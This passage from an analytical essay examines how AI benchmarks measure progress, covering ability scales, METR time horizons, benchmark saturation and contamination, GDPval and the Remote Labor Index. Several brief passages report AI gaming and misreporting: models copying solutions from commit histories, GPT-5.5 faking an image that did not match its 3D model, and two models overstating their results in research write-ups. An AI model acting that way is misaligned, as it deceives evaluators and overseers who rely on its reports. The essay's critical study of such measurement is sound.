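where strength is exp(ability) and hardness is exp(difficulty). The two versions make identical predictions for every model and every task. But the four invented models, whose abilities were −2, 0, 2 and 4, now have strengths of about 0.14, 1, 7.4 and 55. Their progress is steady in one version and explosive in the other, and no test result could show which description is right.

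A change of slope in a chart is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. When Ho and colleagues allowed for one change of pace in their data, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. They ran the same procedure on simulated data in which nothing had accelerated, and it wrongly found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's earlier data appear to support the change, since the doubling time for horizons seemed to fall from seven months to four at around the same time.

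Epoch's and METR's measures may share a distortion, though. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training into the new reasoning models. METR's original tasks also differed in kind between the easy and hard ends. Roughly the easiest quarter were single short actions, while most of the others were longer jobs, on which small gains in reliability per step add up. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models had completed the short tasks. These patterns are consistent with a distortion in both scales, but also with a real acceleration, because reasoning models did arrive in 2024.

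Tests with a different make-up could help decide between these explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch notes that developers haven't focused their recent training on that set-up. It also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The result suggests that the acceleration was uneven but doesn't rule out a general one.

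A more recent claim has similar limits. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate METR made from Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. A speed-up on a benchmark scale would be more convincing if a quantity with its own units, such as the time needed to complete a research project, also changed.

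Some comparisons stay the same however the scale is stretched. If a cheap model reaches the score that an expensive one reached nine months earlier, the lag is nine months whether the axis shows ability, strength or hours. Stretching also doesn't change which of two models came first. It affects only how much better one model appears than another, and forecasts made by extending a curve.

### How far hours of human work help

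An hour has a fixed length and a true zero, so the objection doesn't apply to a time horizon as a measure of time. A ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one and would cost an employer about twice as much in wages. But a model that can do the ten-hour task is not necessarily twice as able as one that can do only the five-hour task.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. On a logarithmic axis, this is about 1.3 doublings, a good but unremarkable step. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute gain would mean that this one update added more ability than all earlier work on AI put together, which hardly anyone who used both models would say. On METR's original tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to solving about six percentage points more of the tasks, so the exponential trend in the horizon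 is close to a straight line when plotted as the percentage of tasks solved.

The exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people work as much as how AI improves. The time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder for them. A mathematician might need an hour to answer a question that would take a beginner months of study, but few people would conclude the mathematician's mind is hundreds of times more powerful. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady improvement in a model will produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

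Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

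Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their scale to time horizons, which puts GPT-4 at about four minutes and OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, at about 46. So in 2023 and 2024 the best models passed through the range where each doubling is easier to achieve. Their horizons have since kept doubling at least as fast, even though each doubling is now harder. Measured by difficulty for AI, progress would then have sped up more than the chart of hours suggests, though that measure also has no natural units.

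The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for METR often having only a few successful human attempts per task, and sometimes none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting the testers' failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of the trend is therefore more certain than any particular horizon, such as 27 hours. The pace could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

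How long a task takes also depends on how much the person already knows about the project. METR's testers start with about as much context as a new employee or an outside contractor. On a few tasks from METR's own codebase, its staff were around ten times as fast as contractors. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the project less than three hours.

METR calls its tasks "self-contained and well-specified", as most benchmark tasks are, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. Its studies of other fields found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Hours are therefore a familiar unit for the scale, but using them doesn't widen the range of work it covers.

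In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success, estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress, but Naam finds the gap has been widening.

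Estimating a horizon from an index score adds error to his ratios, especially for models beyond the range of the original data, and company staff may hand over different kinds of tasks from those METR uses. Even so, uncertainty in METR's human times alone can't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. The gap suggests that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks would be a poor guide to how long a task someone could safely delegate at work.

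### One general factor, and what it leaves out

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they largely do. Ho and colleagues tested how well they could fit models' actual scores using one ability number per model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The average R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 for those with more than 25.

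The ability estimate also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a measure outside the index, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. GPT-5's estimated ability of 2.65 converts to a time horizon of about three hours, not far from the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured. This suggests that benchmark scores reflect more than skill at each particular test.

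But a strong common factor doesn't prove there is one underlying ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. AI models have likewise improved at many things at once as developers used more computing power and better training methods. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time, since general progress couldn't explain most of the correlation among them.

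A single score misses some differences between models. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the main patterns in essentially the same data, and Ho and colleagues report that two of them explained most of the variation. One was close to general ability. He named the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's models. In the index's own results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

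These patterns can distort the scale when the mix of tests changes. If benchmark makers add five hard coding tests and no hard vision tests, a model that excels at coding will rise on the index even if it has improved at nothing else. Epoch AI's recommended successors to classic reasoning tests each drop a feature that most of the linked tests shared, so there is less reason to expect the old general factor to predict results on the new tests.

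A time horizon may poorly predict how models do on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, is harder to apply to such work because the results can't be checked quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a horizon based on checkable tasks can't show how quickly.

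## How long does a reset last?

With a common scale of ability and difficulty, researchers can estimate how long a new test will hold out before any model has taken it. If the new test is harder by a known amount and models improve at a known rate, then

delay = added difficulty / ability gained per month

The delay is the time until models score as well on the new test as they did on the old one when the reset happened.

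METR's time horizon makes this easy to calculate because it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Tasks *k* times as long are log₂ *k* doublings harder. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months,

delay = 3.6 × log₂ *k* months

Each doubling of task length adds a delay of 3.6 months. Making tasks ten times as long is 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), which gives a delay of about 12 months, and making them a hundred times as long gives a delay of about two years.

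Each further year of delay requires tasks ten times as long, which makes every human attempt about ten times as expensive because testers are paid by the hour. The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours. A task ten times that long would take a person nearly seven working weeks, and one a hundred times that long would take well over a year.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, a reset that made tasks ten times as long would have lasted 23 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the same reset would last less than 11 months.

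It also assumes that the new test is harder but requires the same skills and uses the same harness and grading. ARC-AGI-3 broke this assumption, because part of its difficulty came from the harness. Fithian's analysis implies that the delay varies even on METR's own scale, with a tenfold increase in task length causing a shorter delay among short tasks than among long ones.

### Tests and their replacements

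The strict definition of saturation requires comparing several top models, and dated scores for all of them are hard to find. A simpler measure is the date when the best published score first reached 80%. That threshold is low enough that models can usually reach it even if the answer key has errors.

| Test | Opened | Best score at opening | 80% reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | October 2018 | 6 |
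| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | August 2019 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | by February 2026 | 12–18 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | by about May 2026 | at most 8 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | after early 2026 (then 50%) | over 14 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | by September 2026 | at most 14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | not by November 2026 (74.2%) | over 21 |

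GLUE was a collection of nine language tasks, and SuperGLUE was its harder successor. Which test lasted longer depends on the threshold. SuperGLUE lasted half as long as GLUE by the 80% threshold, but scores on both tests started near 70, so models had only about 10 points to gain. Models took 14 months to pass the human score of about 87 on GLUE, and 20 months to pass the human score of about 90 on SuperGLUE.

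Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems with known answers. Models solved less than 2% of the original problems in late 2024. Tier 4 opened with a higher score, 6.3% by o4-mini, because models had improved by then, though most other leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

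Log-odds allow for different starting points, since under the item response formula a steady gain in ability adds the same log-odds each month. Between the first and latest scores, SWE-bench Verified gained about 0.12 log-odds units a month, Humanity's Last Exam 0.16, SWE-Bench Pro 0.32 and Tier 4 0.46. Tier 4's figure is uncertain, because one more wrong answer by GPT-6 Astra would have cut it to 0.40. Scores on the two newer tests rose two to four times as fast as those on the two older ones. Ability may have grown faster, but the newer tests may also have steeper slopes, as Epoch's data suggest for benchmarks released since 2024, or developers may have trained harder for them.

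### The two SWE-bench replacements

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It did so because some tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

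Tests that reject correct code delay the 80% mark, while memorized answers bring it forward. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so 12 to 18 months is a poor estimate of how long the underlying work stayed difficult.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, using an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026), four and a half months after making it.

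Some of the rapid climb may have come from models copying answers rather than solving problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Eight months may therefore understate how long the models would have taken to solve the problems themselves.

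### When a new version is not a reset

SWE-bench Verified was itself a revision, and it raised scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that screening by 93 developers removed 68.3% of the original tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original. Some of the gain came from Verified's larger share of short tasks, but scores also rose within groups of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

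In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% on the benchmark's full question set. The makers had discarded any question that leading models could answer (AgentWiki, *Humanity's Last Exam*), so a low first score was almost certain. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

No other test in the table has gone so long without a model reaching 80%, but bad questions may be part of the reason. Fable 5.2 would score just above 80% if correcting the exam helped it about as much as Zhai and colleagues measured, although a model with a higher score has less to gain from the corrections.

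The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. That is below Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the older exam, but the gap doesn't show a reset, because the models differ and Opus 5.5 had no tools. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis warns against comparing even its own results on the two exams. Its version of the older exam has 2,158 text-only questions, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images. The cleaned-up questions could well be easier for the same model.

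A correction can also determine whether scores on a test ever reach the threshold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed seven more in June 2026. If all 19 faults had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version, and no model could have reached the 80% threshold.

Artificial Analysis has lowered scores on one test by removing easy questions, as MMLU-Pro did. It now scores models on a "hard subset" of 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 19 of the others scores 70% on the full set and 47.5% on the subset. Each remaining problem is as hard as before, so the added difficulty in the formula is zero and so is the delay, despite the lower score. Only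 the date for reaching 80% changes, because a model now needs to solve 32 of the hard problems, whereas 26 plus the 30 easy ones would have been enough on the full set.

Models can also score high on a new test as soon as it is released. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, consists of 544 simple prompts in groups of four. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter score, which requires consistent success across a whole group, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the test was already saturated by the 80% threshold when it was released.

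### Infinitely many resets in a finite time

People can keep resetting benchmarks indefinitely, but it doesn't follow that they can stay ahead indefinitely. Zeno's paradox, which Shipper tried out and then dropped, shows why. Suppose the first reset lasts *T* months and each later one lasts a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, all of them together last

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *r*)

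If the first lasts 12 months and each later one half as long as the last, infinitely many resets fit into 24 months.

We can also derive *r* from the race between Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise has a head start *D* and moves at speed *u*, while Achilles runs at speed *v*. Achilles reaches the tortoise's starting point after time *T* = *D*/*v*. By then the tortoise has moved *uT* further, which takes Achilles another *uT*/*v* to cover. Each stage therefore takes *r* = *u*/*v* times as long as the one before, and Achilles catches up after a total time of *D*/(*v* − *u*).

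For benchmarks, *D* is the difficulty that the first reset adds, *v* is how fast models improve, and *u* is how fast people can raise the difficulty of problems they still handle better than models do. At METR's latest rate, models gain about 3.3 doublings a year. If people manage one doubling a year and the first reset makes tasks ten times as long, then *r* is 0.3. The first reset lasts 12 months, and all later ones together add only about five months.

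Shipper expects experts to use AI to find and set harder problems, which would raise *u* along with *v*. If the two stay equal, *r* is 1, the resets never get shorter and the sum has no limit. His claim of a lasting lead in ability therefore requires AI to make experts better at setting and solving new problems as quickly as it improves on its own. A benchmark's life reflects how fast models improve and how hard its makers made it at the start, but not how fast experts improve.

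The ARC-AGI series seems to be the best real example of shrinking intervals. Models took about 61 months to reach 80% on the first version, from November 2019 to December 2024, and about 12 months on the second. On the third, they took about five and a half months with OpenAI's settings, or just over eight under the standard harness. The second interval was 20% as long as the first. The third was 46% as long as the second with OpenAI's settings, or about 70% as long under the standard harness.

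Counting from March 2025, when the second version opened, and assuming that each new version opens as soon as models reach 80% on the last one, these ratios predict three different ends to the series:

| Ratio | Total for the second and all later versions | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15 months | June 2026 |
| 0.46 | 22 months | January 2027 |
| 0.7 | 40 months | July 2028 |

Models reached 80% on the third version only after the first date had passed. Changing the harness moves the predicted end by a year and a half. Under the middle ratio, infinitely many versions would be over by about the time the foundation plans to open the fourth version.

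Three intervals give only two ratios, which are far too few to show that the ratio is constant. The foundation also decided what each version tested, how hard it was and when it opened. A harder second version would have lasted longer and produced a different ratio, even if the models had improved in the same way. The length of the first interval depended more on when reasoning models arrived than on any regular rate.

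The sum also leaves out the time it takes to build a test. If each new version takes at least six months to build, and work on it can't start until models have mastered the last one, ten versions take at least five years, however quickly models master them. The resets would then have no end date. But if models kept mastering each version faster than the last, they would spend a growing share of the time at the top of the latest test while its makers built the next. Resets could continue forever with people ahead for only a few days each year.

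### Why resets can look shorter than they are

A list of only the tests that models have mastered will tend to show models mastering newer tests faster, even if nothing has changed. A test that opened in March 2026 can be on the list by December only if models mastered it within nine months, while one from 2019 could have taken five years. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to choose tests when they open and follow all of them, including those that models haven't mastered.

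Tests on which models progress slowly also get less attention. *Finding Unsaturated Evals* (Gao, 2026) lists several on which the best models still scored low in early 2026, including the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects (4.2%), and ZeroBench, a set of visual questions (23%). A history based on such tests would look very different from one based on the headline benchmarks. Some of these tests will presumably stay hard for years, but if companies stop reporting a test, its scores may stay low only because nobody has run newer models on it.

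A test's makers have some control over its opening score and over the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a shorter version of the original, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. That is a difference of 2.7 in log-odds, more than the 2.1 between SWE-bench Verified's opening score and 80%. A weak harness at the start can therefore make a test look as though it will last much longer than it does. Later changes also matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were running out of tokens.

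Companies can also train for a test once they know about it. FrontierMath allows a check on this, because OpenAI funded it and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI didn't have (25%) and three of the 28 it had (11%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that access helped. General practice on problems of the same style remains possible, since it would help equally with both groups.

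OpenAI found a much larger difference in cybersecurity. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had learned about older flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws found between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove that the old ones came from memory. But Astra, which came only about two months after Sol, also did much better on the new set, so its improvement wasn't confined to the older flaws.

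### What the intervals mean for each view

Shipper's argument depends on how long a reset lasts compared with a career. At METR's current rate, making the work ten times as long protects it for about a year, much less time than it takes to train a senior engineer. Experts would need a steady supply of such resets, and would have to learn each new kind of problem before models could solve it. He can fairly reply that firms need time to notice a new ability, trust it and reorganise around it, so experts may keep their jobs well after models reach 80% on a benchmark. But that delay would also protect people who were no more capable than the models.

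For the reasons above, the shorter intervals in the ARC Prize Foundation's series are weak evidence that the gap between people and machines is closing. They show that models learn each kind of task sooner, but not how many other kinds remain. They also don't bear directly on Chollet's criterion for AGI, because designers could run out of suitable tasks after a test that lasted three years or one that lasted three weeks.

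The table shows several fast recoveries, which fit the view that the trend is real. Models went from 6.3% to 97.6% on Tier 4 in 14 months, and scores have climbed steadily even on the slowest test. But the formula predicts a particular delay only if someone measures the added difficulty before models take the test, and none of the test makers in the table did so on a scale shared with the earlier test. Without that measurement, almost any delay can be made to fit the trend afterward by assuming that a test that lasted longer was harder.

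Critics can attribute these recoveries to practice and leaked answers, and there is good evidence that this explains at least part of the rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified. The explanation fits Tier 4 less well, because its problems were private and GPT-5 Pro did at least as well on those OpenAI had never seen as on the others. A better test would use two sets of equally hard problems, publishing one and keeping even the existence of the other secret. If scores recovered in eight months on the published set but took three years on the secret one, most of the quick recovery would have come from training for the test.

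## Can choosing the problem be tested?

To test Shipper's strong claim, researchers must give the model some choice of problem. Some newer tests do this to a degree, but OpenAI's GDPval, one of Shipper's own examples, gives the model very little choice.

### What goes into a GDPval prompt

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, lawyers and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with files attached, and the finished work that a professional produced, which takes about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the professional's work with a model's without being told which is which, though they could sometimes guess because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by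 name. Grading the 220 published tasks took 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each, because each model made three attempts at every task and three experts judged each attempt.

In the first results, the experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the professional's, and GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the leading models were at about 85% by May 2026, according to Every. Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running the tasks in September, when GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. OpenAI could keep the same tasks and still reset the scores by comparing each model's work with a strong model's instead of a professional's.

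Shipper quotes a task in which the model plays an auditor with a spreadsheet of figures on financial crime risk. The prompt sets the confidence level at 90% and the tolerable error rate at 10%. It specifies which columns to compare and which countries and business units the sample must cover, gives a change of more than 20% as a reason to include a figure, and describes the tabs of the finished spreadsheet. He calls the human judgement that goes into such a prompt "smuggled intelligence", because people who see only the score don't know it is there.

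The prompt provides information by listing five business units that need checking because of past problems, which no auditor could learn from the spreadsheet alone. The instruction to include figures that were zero in both quarters is closer to judgement, and a good auditor might have thought of it unprompted. A fair test of framing would include the information and leave out the judgement.

Even this prompt leaves the model to decide whether the sample is meant to detect errors or estimate how common they are. If the auditor wants a 90% chance of catching at least one error when 10% of the figures are wrong, the sample needs 22 figures, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. To estimate the error rate to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence, the usual formula gives 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1², or 68 figures.

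### The short-prompt experiment

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed guidance on where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

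This supports Shipper's reading of GDPval, since part of the original score depended on guidance from whoever wrote the prompt. As with the shortened bug reports in *RealSWE*, it is weaker evidence that people are ahead of AI, because the paper reports no trial in which people worked from the short prompts. The professionals knew the background to the job when they did their work.

A fuller experiment would give both versions to people who were new to the job. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of work that graders accept:

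| | Full prompt | Short prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts new to the job | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Model | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

Without the guidance, the experts score 15 points lower. The model's score drops by 20 points more than theirs, and that difference measures how much worse the model is at framing the problem. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new model to see whether the difference shrinks.

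Some guidance only has to be written once. When the researchers gave GPT-5 instructions for checking its work that mentioned no particular task, it inspected its own files as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. People had to work out those instructions, but anyone can reuse them, so this kind of smuggled intelligence doesn't give experts continuing work.

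### How much time framing takes

Whether the human contribution matters economically depends partly on how long it takes. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets a model try a job once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

where *w* is the model's win rate. On average the expert would need 404 minutes to do the job and 109 minutes to review the model's version. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so it took about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total is 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

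At a win rate of 85%, the same formula gives 174 minutes, which makes the expert 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing would still take 109 minutes. Skipping the review would be risky. When experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis.

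The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. If that took an hour, the total with GPT-5 would be 420 minutes, longer than doing the job by hand. With the 85% model, which represents the leading models of May 2026, the total would be 234 minutes, still a large saving.

### Whole freelance projects

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval to correlate with real usefulness, but they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a profession. They say the same of the Remote Labor Index, although its tasks are larger.

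*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The model receives a client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

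The model has to plan the project, choose the software and decide when the result is good enough. But the client has already decided what to commission, and every brief contains enough information to finish the job. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to the client, which is how a freelancer might discover that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher results from July 2026: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the same figures.

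The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for the best system. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects. The two percentages match 35 successes in 218 projects and 38 in 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the remaining 22.

The best score rose by about 0.23 log-odds a month, faster than on Humanity's Last Exam (0.16) but slower than on SWE-Bench Pro (0.32). Some of that came from a better harness. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents got up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The published results include no older model in the new harness, so they don't show how much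 of the gain came from the models.

A score of 15.8% is weak support for Shipper, because the reasons for failure mostly have little to do with framing. At the launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An agent that makes this mistake has understood what the client wants but either can't produce it or hasn't checked its work.

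The freelance projects also don't fit METR's way of measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, whereas on GDPval their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Models also still couldn't do some jobs that a professional can finish quickly, such as transcribing music. Nobody can therefore use a time horizon to predict when models will reach 80% on the index.

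### Judging the result

Framing a job includes deciding what counts as a good result, and models are still poor at applying that standard to finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It matched the human verdicts on older models because the researchers had tuned it to do so. On newer models, it passed far more work than people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. Catching the mismatch requires opening the 3D file and looking at the shape.

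The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help track progress. The critic agent also improved results, which suggests that models can do part of this work even though they can't yet be trusted with the final decision.

Human judgement may also become less reliable here. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at the launch, but nearly all the work was bad, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

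### Choosing experiments

Research requires more than following instructions, because much of it is deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that decision separately from carrying it out. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a model would gain no advantage just from being better at programming.

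Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, a harder standard than their average attempt. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the trend was smooth, models first matched the best experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5's result.

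This is the best evidence that models can choose what to do next. It doesn't show that they can choose a research question, because the tasks came with the test. The test also measures computing power, but a laboratory with plenty of computers and few researchers might care more about speed or the importance of the findings.

Anthropic's TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) comes closer to testing whether a model can choose a research question. The model sees two proposals for AI safety research and is asked which is better. The answer key contains experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs, and other researchers agree with it an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key 48% of the time with little reasoning and 60% with the most. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error with 92 pairs is about five points, so even the higher score is only marginally better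 than chance.

It is hard to tell from this result who has better judgement. TasteVal uses experiments to check whether a choice was good, but TASTE uses people's preferences as the standard, so a model would lose marks for recognising a promising idea that most researchers had underrated. TASTE can therefore show that a model has matched researchers' taste, but not that it has surpassed it. Anthropic could get round this by running some of the proposed projects to see which produced useful results, though that would cost much more.

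### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Picking good experiments may not be enough to produce a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

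Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task. Some of the original failure therefore probably came from difficulty in making the method work. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because people try many training methods that fail and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. A fairer human baseline would be a group of researchers with the same budget who hadn't seen the method either.

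In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose results were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. As Shipper would predict, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the agents' results on both.

Two rejections are very little evidence, though. If reviewers accepted a quarter of human-written papers, they would reject both papers in an independent pair 56% of the time (0.75²). The original authors had also answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter about a different approach or better at spotting mistakes.

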